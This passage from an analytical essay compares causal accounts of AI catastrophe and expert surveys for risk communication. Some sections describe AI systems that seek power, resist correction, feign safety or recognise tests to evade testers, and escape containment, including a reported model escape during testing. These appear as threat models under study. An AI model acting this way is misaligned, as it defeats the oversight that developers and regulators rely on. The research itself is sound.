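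The comparison fails because the experts in these cases mostly disagreed about magnitudes within an agreed list of causes. They could agree that a transplant epidemic requires a virus, an infected patient and a way to spread, while disagreeing about how likely each was. For power lines, one causal link was in doubt. The geoengineering scholars disagreed about whether one factor increased or decreased another, as well as by how much, but they worked from a single list of concepts. The researchers had supplied that list, which may have made the scholars appear to agree more than they did. Nanoparticles come closest to an exception because specialists had competing ideas about how the particles might damage the body, though any such damage requires the particles to reach the body first.

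For loss of control, experts dispute which boxes belong in the diagram. One might start with an AI system that acquires goals its developers never intended, while another might deny that such systems will have goals in any sense that matters. They can't express this disagreement as different probabilities in the same diagram. Misuse is much more like the transplant case. Someone has to want to cause mass harm, get help from an AI system, make a weapon and release it, and experts can work from that sequence even if they disagree about every probability. The techniques in these studies should therefore transfer better to misuse than to loss of control.

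The last box in the diagram is hard to define by any route. Fischhoff warned in a 2013 talk against assuming that anyone can define risk objectively. Counting lost years instead of deaths, for example, gives more weight to the deaths of young people. With AI, some people would call it a catastrophe if everyone lived comfortably but had no say over society, and others would not, so two experts could agree on every arrow and still disagree about what belongs in the last box.

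Fischhoff warns against relying on whichever experts and evidence are easiest to find. His example is a model of a disease outbreak from contaminated drinking water, which includes the contamination itself, media coverage, the health department's awareness and whether people boil their water. For AI, the easiest experts to find may be the people who build the systems. They know a great deal about how a system behaves in testing, but probably less about how quickly a government would notice a problem or whether anyone would obey an order to switch the system off.

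## Causal accounts of AI catastrophe that could serve as the expert model

A team that needs an expert model of AI catastrophe can start from several published accounts of how a catastrophe could happen, and from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's influential account of why ordinary institutions could prevent it. These accounts differ in form as well as content, and most were written for researchers or policymakers.

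The expert model's causal form matters because people who argue about existential risk from AI disagree largely about causes. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies 37% of the two sides' disagreements as disputes about causal models, 25% as disputes about forecasts and 19% as disputes about facts. A leaflet that only corrected facts would not address most of the disagreement.

### Carlsmith's six premises

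The best-known causal account ends in loss of control. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Books by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had already made the basic worry familiar. Carlsmith broke it into premises, so readers can say exactly which one they reject.

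The starting condition is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, that makes and carries out plans, and that understands the world well enough to represent what it would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so an APS system whose goals differ from those its makers intended could have a reason to acquire them and to resist correction. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist cleanup.

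| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
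| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. He treated neither number as precise. When he used low and high guesses for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

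The reasons behind the figures would help a mental-models team more than the figures. Carlsmith is unsure of premise 2 because collections of narrow tools might do the work without any single system that plans. On premise 3, he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, but a system could pretend to be safer than it is, or a company under pressure from rivals could release it anyway. Premise 5 is uncertain because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of losing control of the world. After a frightening failure, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or sign treaties. That response could come too late if AI abilities were growing very fast, or if the systems behaved well until resistance was hopeless.

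Carlsmith deliberately did not address which measures would reduce the risk, but these reasons show where people could intervene. Developers can test a system before release, regulators can stop companies from releasing doubtful ones, and governments can respond to early failures.

The link from having a goal to seeking power is contested. It rests on a claim philosophers call instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version of this claim strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe. A person can accept that power is often useful and still doubt that an AI system would pursue it far enough to disempower everyone. A lay reader who doubts this step has therefore found a real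 weakness in the argument.

### What the multiplication hides

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is conditional on the earlier premises, as Carlsmith intended. But he warns that people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose (the figures are invented) that developers are equally likely to be careless or careful. If they are careless, there is an 80% chance that they release a dangerous system and then an 80% chance that nobody stops it. If they are careful, both chances are 20%. Each step has a 50% chance on average, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. The correct answer is 34%, the average of 64% for careless developers and 4% for careful ones. It is higher because developers who have released a dangerous system were probably careless, which makes it more likely that nobody stops it.

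The number of premises also affects the result. Someone who never gives any single step more than 90% can give a six-step argument at most 53%, and the same argument split into twelve steps at most 28%. Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises and again got about 5%, although by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. He also warns that a short argument can hide necessary steps.

AI could also cause a catastrophe in ways that Carlsmith's premises don't cover. A laboratory might build an APS system out of curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2, and a system that lacked one of the three abilities might still seek power. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, and he leaves out misuse altogether. If a second, independent route also had a 5% chance, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.95 ×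 0.95, or almost 10%.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland suspects that Carlsmith's chain pushes readers towards estimates that are too low, because it makes catastrophe look like the outcome that needs everything to go wrong. Asking instead how humanity could reach a position where catastrophe is extremely unlikely makes safety the outcome that needs many things to go right. Neither framing is neutral, and the experiment on pig organs suggests that a team that showed readers six hurdles to catastrophe might reassure them without meaning to.

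### A tree with uncertain gates

A fault tree can show several routes at once. Engineers put the accident at the top and work down to the events that could produce it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, combined such a tree with an influence diagram. Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, and they assume that it comes from a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves itself. The top of their tree looks like this:

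```
catastrophe  (needs both branches)
 |
 +-- AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity  (needs all three)
 |     +-- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible
 |     +-- people create a seed AI
 |     +-- containment fails
 |
 +-- AI uses the advantage harmfully  (needs all three)
       +-- people fail to make its goals safe
       +-- it does not make its own goals safe
       +-- nothing deters it
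```

Removing any one of the six conditions prevents this kind of catastrophe. Barrett and Baum attach five interventions to lower parts of the tree: boards that review risky research, support for safety research, technology that enhances human abilities, restrictions built into the AI, and AI systems that police other AI systems. Barrett and Baum expect governments, companies, universities, funders, civil society and researchers to carry out these interventions.

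The most useful feature for a contested subject is a gate labelled "AND/OR?", which Barrett and Baum use where specialists don't know how safety measures combine. Developers might make an AI's goals safe before it starts improving itself, or they might train it towards safe goals along the way. Either measure may be enough on its own, or success may require both. For illustration, if each measure has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the other, the chance of overall failure is 9% if either is enough and 51% if both are needed. Experts could agree on how likely each measure is to fail and still differ by more than 40 percentage points on the chance of overall failure.

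"And" and "or" gates are easy to confuse. When Barrett and Baum explain containment, they join what should be the same pair of conditions with "or" in one sentence and "and" in the next. A team that draws a tree should ask test readers to say aloud what would have to happen.

Barrett and Baum called their model a first version and gave no probabilities, because they thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. Parts of it now look dated. One of the two main branches for creating a seed AI is the digital copying of a whole human brain, which is not how companies build today's leading systems. The top box is a bigger problem, because Barrett and Baum assume for the purposes of the model that humanity's loss of control over its own destiny is not catastrophic in itself. They acknowledge that people could contest this. Anyone who counts lasting loss of control as an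 AI catastrophe would have to put the disaster one level lower, at the point where an AI gains its advantage.

### Maps of disputes and lists of dangers

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project mapped disagreements about AI risk. In a 2022 summary report, Sam Clarke and colleagues extended a diagram of key disputed hypotheses that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah had published in 2019. Many boxes in the map hold questions, such as how suddenly AI abilities will grow or whether a trained system will develop goals its makers did not choose. Arrows show how the answer to one question should affect the others and the eventual outcome. The researchers also built a software version in which users can enter their own probabilities.

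MTAIR therefore keeps many of the alternative routes and dependencies that a chain leaves out. However, some of its arrows represent evidence rather than causation. For example, how evolution produced human intelligence may be evidence about how hard it is to build an intelligent machine, but it isn't something anyone can change to make AI safer. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff's rule permits such arrows, since knowing one thing changes what a person should expect of another. A lay reader looking for ways to reduce the risk could still mistake them for causes. The map would be more useful to the team than to its audience, for instance as a list of disputes to raise with experts.

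A much simpler starting point is *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. They name four sources of catastrophe and match each with a type of cause:

- Malicious use is an intentional cause, as when terrorists use AI to create a deadly pathogen.
- AI races are a structural cause, because competition pushes companies or armies to hand over decisions too soon.
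- Organisational risks are an accidental cause, such as a disaster at a company with poor safety practices.
- Rogue AIs are an internal cause, because the system itself pursues goals that harm people.

Most people could follow this list, and a team could use it to check its diagram for obvious gaps. But the list has no arrows to show how the four headings affect one another. A race could make a company cut its safety testing, which could cause an accident or let a rogue system loose, so one disaster might belong under three headings. A reader who learned only the list couldn't tell whether slowing the race would also reduce the other dangers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes analyses in this tradition as hard to use directly for setting priorities or comparing policies.

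Later work has begun to add the causal links that a list of risks leaves out. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes dangers along seven dimensions, such as intent and reach, and then traces the steps from hazard to harm. A list also leaves out how risks change over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people could prevent catastrophic misuse for years and then suffer it once the technology, the institutions or the people involved had changed. A diagram that shows misuse as a single event would wrongly suggest that preventing it once prevents it permanently.

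### A loop in which nobody attacks

Gradual loss of human influence fits badly into a tree with an accident at the top. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who follow orders.

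If AI does the work more cheaply, companies and states no longer need people to do it. Companies that insist on human decisions lose out to companies that don't, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to one that lives on oil revenue. The effects also spread from one system to another. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying for rules that let them replace more. The arrows in the expert model form a loop, so a small change can grow even though everyone is acting sensibly.

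People could end up living comfortably in a rich society but having no say in how it is run, or they could be unable to afford land and energy because AI systems outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss of influence could become permanent and might even end in human extinction.

Remedies can also backfire when the causes form a loop. If the state shares out the profits from AI, people keep their incomes but come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people are losing and finding ways to protect it, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

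This is the only one of the catastrophe accounts in which ordinary citizens' choices are part of the mechanism. Voting and shopping are controls that weaken over time. If the account is right, a vote on how AI may replace officials matters more now than after the replacement is complete.

Critics can dispute several arrows. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress, and a loop that depends on ever cheaper AI would slow down if progress did. The comparison with oil is also uncertain. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one through decades of large oil revenues. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a state's partial independence from taxpayers, but it doesn't show that they would survive if the state also needed hardly any workers or soldiers.

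A team may be able to use both this loop and Carlsmith's chain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives two separate reasons to expect AI to take over important decisions. People may hand decisions over to cut costs and keep up with competitors, or AI systems may seize control of them in pursuit of their own goals. Handing decisions over could make a seizure easier, because a power-seeking system would have less to seize in an economy that AI already ran.

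### Putting numbers on one scenario at a time

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI return to the engineering tradition with a narrower aim. They break a danger into specific scenarios and estimate the harm from each. They have tested the method mostly on cyberattacks. For one type of attack, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does.

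Suppose (again with invented figures) that ten groups each make two attempts a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success does $50 million in damage. The expected damage is 10 × 2 × 0.05 × $50 million, or $50 million a year. If an AI model lets each group make three attempts a year and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $120 million a year. The $70 million increase is the model's contribution, which the researchers call uplift.

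The work has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone could estimate.
3. Estimate the harm with little or no help from AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what AI adds, such as scores on a standard test of hacking skill.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the estimates by computer simulation to get a range of possible harm.

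The experts use a structured procedure for group estimates to give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. The simulation then repeatedly picks values from those ranges. The result might be that a model with a certain test score has a 10% chance of causing more than $1 billion of damage a year. A regulator could compare this figure with a legal limit, as aviation authorities do with the chance of a fatal failure per flight hour. Because few people know both AI and the relevant hazard well, Murray and colleagues also try using language models as estimators, after checking the models' answers against those of human experts.

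This account is the closest in the field to the radon model, because each step has a definite quantity and some of those quantities could be checked against what happens. But Murray and colleagues concede that there is too little data on harm from AI to test most such models properly. They intend the method for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It fits loss of control least well, since its main formula uses the numbers of human attackers and their attempts. They do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, so other accounts would have to cover gradual loss of influence.

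### The case that AI is normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives a different causal account. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, with profound but slow effects. In a guide to the essay, in the newsletter of the same name, they describe a long causal chain between an increase in what AI can do and its impact on society. Narayanan divides this chain into four stages in a set of slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers invent a method, such as a language model, and companies make it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users then find uses for it, and eventually people and organisations change how they work.

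Each stage has its own maximum speed. Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models for nearly a year after their release, until GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that harm happens when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. A system can't misuse a power station unless it can reach the controls, and people decide how well to protect them. Many limits on AI's power are therefore outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor deny that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They also think people can control AI without a scientific breakthrough and without first solving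 the problem of giving it the right goals.

To counter misuse, they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* explains that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads the defences. If a terrorist obtained a leaked model and used it to make a virus, disease surveillance and vaccines could still limit the outbreak.

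Past forecasts give this account some support. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted the technology very well in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor report that his predictions about its social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, and that he conceded this to one of them. One forecaster's record is limited evidence, but it concerns the disputed arrow from technical ability to social effect.

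The disagreement with Carlsmith is partly about premise 5. Someone who accepted his first four figures but gave only a 1% chance that misaligned AI would go on to disempower humanity would put the total at 0.13%. Carlsmith also expects recalls, laws and treaties to contain many failures, so the two accounts share some boxes. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that combining their view with that of *AI 2027* may produce an inconsistent mixture, because the two rest on different ideas of how technology affects society.

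Their opponents dispute nearly every important arrow. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of their claims, including that adoption will be slow, that AI progress has speed limits and that control is sufficient. The competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe raises another difficulty. Air traffic control can keep old equipment because no rival will replace it, but a trading firm that waits ten years for better safeguards may not survive. The Hugging Face incident also blurs the line between development and deployment, because the model escaped during testing. However, the incident fell far short of catastrophe, and ordinary institutions might well contain many such failures.

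Narayanan and Kapoor have also made predictions that would count against their view if they turned out to be wrong. They don't expect AI to meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI did, it would have one of the advantages that Carlsmith's argument requires, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that human limits rarely matter much would look weaker.

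### Comparing the candidates

| Account | Outcome covered | Mechanism | Points of intervention | Is any box a citizen's choice? | What a lay reader could follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Permanent disempowerment by AI before 2070 | AI systems seek power to serve unintended goals | Testing, release decisions, response to early failures | No | The order of the steps, but probably not the definitions |
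| Barrett and Baum | Catastrophe from self-improving superintelligence | Failed containment and unsafe goals | Five named interventions | No | The six conditions |
| MTAIR | Several catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI | Answers to disputed questions combine | Mostly technical research and governance | No | Single questions, but not the whole map |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Misuse, races, accidents and rogue AI | Four types of cause, mostly unconnected | Measures for each source, such as limits on access | No | Nearly all of it |
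| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual, permanent loss of influence | Institutions stop needing people | Measuring and protecting human influence | Yes, voting and buying | The examples more easily than the feedback |
| Murray and colleagues | Measurable harm from one scenario | Attackers × attempts × success × damage | Any step of the attack | No | The multiplication, but not where the estimates come from |
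| *AI as Normal Technology* | Large but slow change, with catastrophe unlikely | Slow adoption and limits outside the AI | Deployment and society's defences | Partly, through how people adopt AI | Most of it, helped by familiar comparisons |

A team could use several of these accounts and still miss a route to catastrophe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes experts who expect superintelligence to stay under its owners' control. In this "dominance doctrine", the danger is that the first country or company to build it could overpower everyone else. The AI might pass every safety test and obey every order, so neither Carlsmith's chain nor Barrett and Baum's tree would show a failure. People in the defeated countries could still suffer a lasting loss of control over their future.

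The fifth column of the table shows the most serious problem for risk communication, which is that none of these models includes a box for a voter. Their purposes didn't require one. Carlsmith wanted to help people disagree productively, Barrett and Baum wanted to support risk analysis, and Murray and colleagues wrote for developers and regulators deciding whether to release a model. A mental-models team would have to add the box and find out which other parts of the model a voter can influence.

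Voters' support for the incident-reporting rule makes it more likely to pass. The rule makes companies report failures, and the reports help governments correct problems before they grow, which lowers the probability of Carlsmith's premise 5. If the rule cut that probability from 40% to 36%, his overall figure would fall from 5.1% to 4.6%, a reduction of about a tenth. If there were also a separate 5% route to catastrophe that the rule didn't affect, the rule would remove only about a twentieth of the combined risk.

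The rule's value also depends on the causal account. It might do very little in Kulveit and colleagues' loop, because a company that lawfully replaces its staff with AI has no incident to report. It would be more useful in Narayanan and Kapoor's account, because early warnings help institutions adapt.

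## Drawing one reference model from AI experts who disagree

An incident-reporting rule would help much more under some accounts of AI catastrophe than others, so a mental-models team has to decide whose account to use as its expert model. The team could ask experts, but their answers depend a good deal on whom it asks and how it words the question.

### Tool or agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Their ratings of nine statements fell into two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation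 and control.

These are tendencies, and many people don't fit either cluster. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve researchers' concern.

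Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from safety research. Most (63%) had at best heard of instrumental convergence, the claim Carlsmith uses to link goals to power-seeking. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) well, only 15% thought we can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

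This applies the deficit model to experts, and the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowing about it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view (0.23 squared). Worry may also lead people to read safety research, rather than the other way round. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell on the dangers of AI, and none clearly changed anyone's mind. But reading a short excerpt is not the same as knowing a field, so the experiment doesn't refute the deficit model either. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

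### Two hundred and seventy-two experts and 24 risks

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, then answer again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years. The top level, "catastrophic", was set far below human extinction, at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy.

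On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as usual. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, and at 12% if organisations took cost-effective precautions. The same precautions lowered their estimate for misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones) by eight points, to 9%.

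The panel agreed most about who is vulnerable and who should act. It rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. It agreed much less about the chance of catastrophe, particularly from misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentrated power, which have no track record on which to base an estimate.

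The averages don't show how much the experts disagree. An average of 20% can come from a panel in which everyone says 20%, or from one in which half say zero and half say 40%. The published interval for dangerous capabilities, about 17% to 26%, describes uncertainty about the experts' average, not the range of their opinions.

A team couldn't turn the experts' numbers into a diagram even if they all matched, because experts may have imagined different causal pathways to the same level of harm, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Their category of dangerous capabilities covers misuse, misalignment and accidents. The panel may also be more worried than AI experts in general. Some members nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks they said they knew about, which probably favours people who take those risks seriously.

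The most useful finding for a team drawing a diagram may be that the disagreements differ in kind. Who is exposed to a risk is largely a factual question. Whether a company that rents out computing power should be held responsible for what its customers do with it depends largely on how people think about blame. Factual disputes can go into an influence diagram as contested links, but disputes about blame don't belong there, because more evidence about causes wouldn't resolve them.

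### What researchers say when nobody mentions extinction

In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed people who had recently posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They asked a more open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 respondents answered. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk.

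O'Donovan and colleagues see this finding as a corrective to a public debate that a few powerful voices dominate. It suggests that extinction isn't what most researchers think of first. But it doesn't show that the other 97% dismiss the risk, because each could name only one main worry. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well answer "misinformation" because they had seen some recently.

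The 3.4% also depends on which answers the coders counted. Karanam, who did most of the coding, points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning AI. Adding that group and those who mentioned advanced AI, unspecified safety fears or human disempowerment brings the total to at most 12%. Some of the worries about malicious use may also have been about catastrophic attacks, though few people gave details.

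Asking for probabilities produces a very different picture. Field cites an earlier survey by AI Impacts in which roughly 40% of researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide how unsure they are. That is a fair criticism, but open questions are also biased, towards whatever people have thought about lately. A leaflet could quote either survey accurately and still mislead its readers. "Only 3% of AI researchers worry most about extinction" sounds dismissive and "40% of AI researchers see a serious chance of catastrophe" sounds alarming, but the same researcher could see a serious chance of catastrophe and still not worry most about extinction.

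The two surveys do agree that worry is associated with beliefs about what AI will become. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

### Where the arguments part

Surveys like these show that experts disagree, but not which arrows in the causal model they disagree about. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out through an adversarial collaboration, in which worried and sceptical experts worked together to find the source of their dispute. *Why They Disagree* reports that the two sides hardly converged over months of work, but learned that they were arguing over causal models and forecasts rather than morals.

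Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong reached much the same conclusion in *Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026) without bringing people together. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from nearly 500 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview series. Two models worked separately, and a third reconciled their results. Each argument consisted of a conclusion and its premises, which were labelled as facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values.

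Of the conclusions, 209 were about existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one and removed the 40 pairs in which both came from the same person, which left 9,182. They then used the models to check whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions, and found that nobody could in 82% of the pairs. The figure was 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for arguments about human relationships, where optimists and pessimists were often talking about different things.

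Next, the models identified the conflicting premises and picked out the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others. If speakers clashed equally often over every kind of premise, the two columns below would match.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40% | 29% |
| Forecast | 26% | 11% |
| Fact | 19% | 39% |
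| Value | 11% | 17% |
| Definition | 4% | 5% |

So the guests talked mostly about facts but disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence for ever, but both regard extinction as unacceptable. Their arguments clash at seven points. The three underlying disagreements are whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the usual history of countermeasures is any guide to a disaster that allows no second chance. The other four, including whether developers can guarantee that an AI will obey, follow from the first.

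The percentages may understate moral disagreement, because people often leave their values unsaid and the models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises from the rest of the argument. The adversarial collaboration makes this less worrying, because opponents who talk for months have time to discover that they want different things. Human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but that check did not cover the later sorting of disagreements. The 82% also describes podcast guests rather than AI experts in general. Some were not AI researchers, and people with firm views probably make more appealing guests than people who, like many in Field's survey, partly agree with both sides.

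### The same answer for different reasons

Experts can also agree on how large a risk is while using different mental models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's AI models is low because the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

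METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They trusted the safeguards and the alignment training much less, and didn't think the report could confidently rule out misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

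METR and Anthropic would both tick "low" on a questionnaire. But METR's main reason no longer holds once a model is capable enough, while Anthropic could still point to its training and safeguards. A team that recorded only the shared rating could not tell when the two would stop agreeing, so it should ask each expert what would change their answer.

### One school, one diagram or several

The simplest choice is to adopt one school's model, such as Carlsmith's chain or Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption. The model is then coherent and gives the coders of lay interviews a definite standard. This can be honest if the leaflet describes the model as one group's view, but it is misleading if the team presents it as what experts know. In Field's survey, 37% of the experts agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and a team using Carlsmith's chain would mark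 a lay reader wrong for saying the same. The choice also favours some policies before anyone has discussed them, because a diagram with no route through power-seeking AI gives readers little reason to want a pause.

A combined diagram keeps everything the schools share and marks the contested links with question marks. Readers can see that people who disagree about extinction may agree about what a safety test does, much as the geoengineering scholars' maps revealed agreements across camps. But a question mark looks the same whether experts split 50–50 or 95–5, so the diagram also needs to show how many are on each side. Another problem is that readers can combine links into views that no expert holds. If a reader can accept or reject each of five contested links, there are 32 possible models. Experts' beliefs come in clusters, so a reader who chooses link by link may end up with the kind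 of inconsistent mixture that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

Parallel models, one for each school, avoid this problem and come closer to how experts think. They also work better when the schools disagree about which boxes belong in the diagram. However, readers have to study two or three diagrams instead of one, and may choose the one whose authors they like. Two diagrams side by side also suggest two equal camps, and it isn't obvious how many diagrams to draw, since LeCun expects good AI systems to stop bad ones, while Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on slow adoption and ordinary institutions.

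All three options depend on who counts as an expert. Suppose a team marks a link as contested when at least a fifth of its panel takes each side. By Field's figures, only 15% of respondents who know scalable oversight well think we can always switch off a misbehaving AI, so a panel of them would probably leave that link unmarked. A panel of the other respondents would mark it, because 41% of them think we can.

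No panel of experts is neutral. Saeri and colleagues accepted people with two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. O'Donovan and colleagues invited anyone who had posted a paper in certain branches of computer science. Safety specialists have thought hardest about how catastrophe might happen, but people who think a danger is imaginary seldom make a career of studying it, so a panel of specialists will contain too few doubters. Machine-learning researchers know how developers build AI systems, but many have never examined the arguments about catastrophe.

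It would be better to choose experts separately for each arrow in the model. Machine-learning researchers can judge whether training removes a bad habit, security specialists whether a system could get out of a locked-down network, and political scientists whether a government would act on a warning. Each group should include known doubters, and the team should publish who was in it.

Some critics would dispute the whole diagram. The investor Marc Andreessen, one of the podcast guests, argues that claims about existential risk are untestable, an objection that applies to every arrow leading to the last box. If the team marked every dispute of this sort on the diagram, readers would learn only that experts disagree, so Andreessen's objection belongs in a sentence beside it.

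For the rest, the team can mark only the root disagreements. In the podcast study, pairs with a conflict between premises averaged 2.6 such conflicts but only 1.7 roots. The team can also leave out marks that make no difference to the reader's decision. With those two rules, a combined diagram seems the best choice for misuse, where experts mostly accept the same boxes, and for decisions about loss of control that depend on something both sides recognise, such as testing. Parallel models are better for explaining why one person expects catastrophe and another doesn't.

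### A fragment of a combined diagram

Suppose the reader has to decide whether to support a law requiring independent tests before a company releases an advanced AI model. The diagram below covers one route to loss of control. An arrow means that one thing makes another more likely, or less likely if the arrow has a minus sign. Question marks show contested links, and the asterisk shows a contested forecast.

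```
         law requires outside tests                  AI recognises tests
                      |                                       |
                      |                                       | (-) B?
                      +----------> testers catch it <---------+

|

| (-)

v
AI abilities --A?--> AI seeks -----> power-seeking -----> lasting loss
grow fast *          power           AI in use            of control
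     |                                                         ^
     | (-)                                                     | (-) C?
     +-------------------> defences are ready -----------------+
```

| Mark | Who disagrees | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
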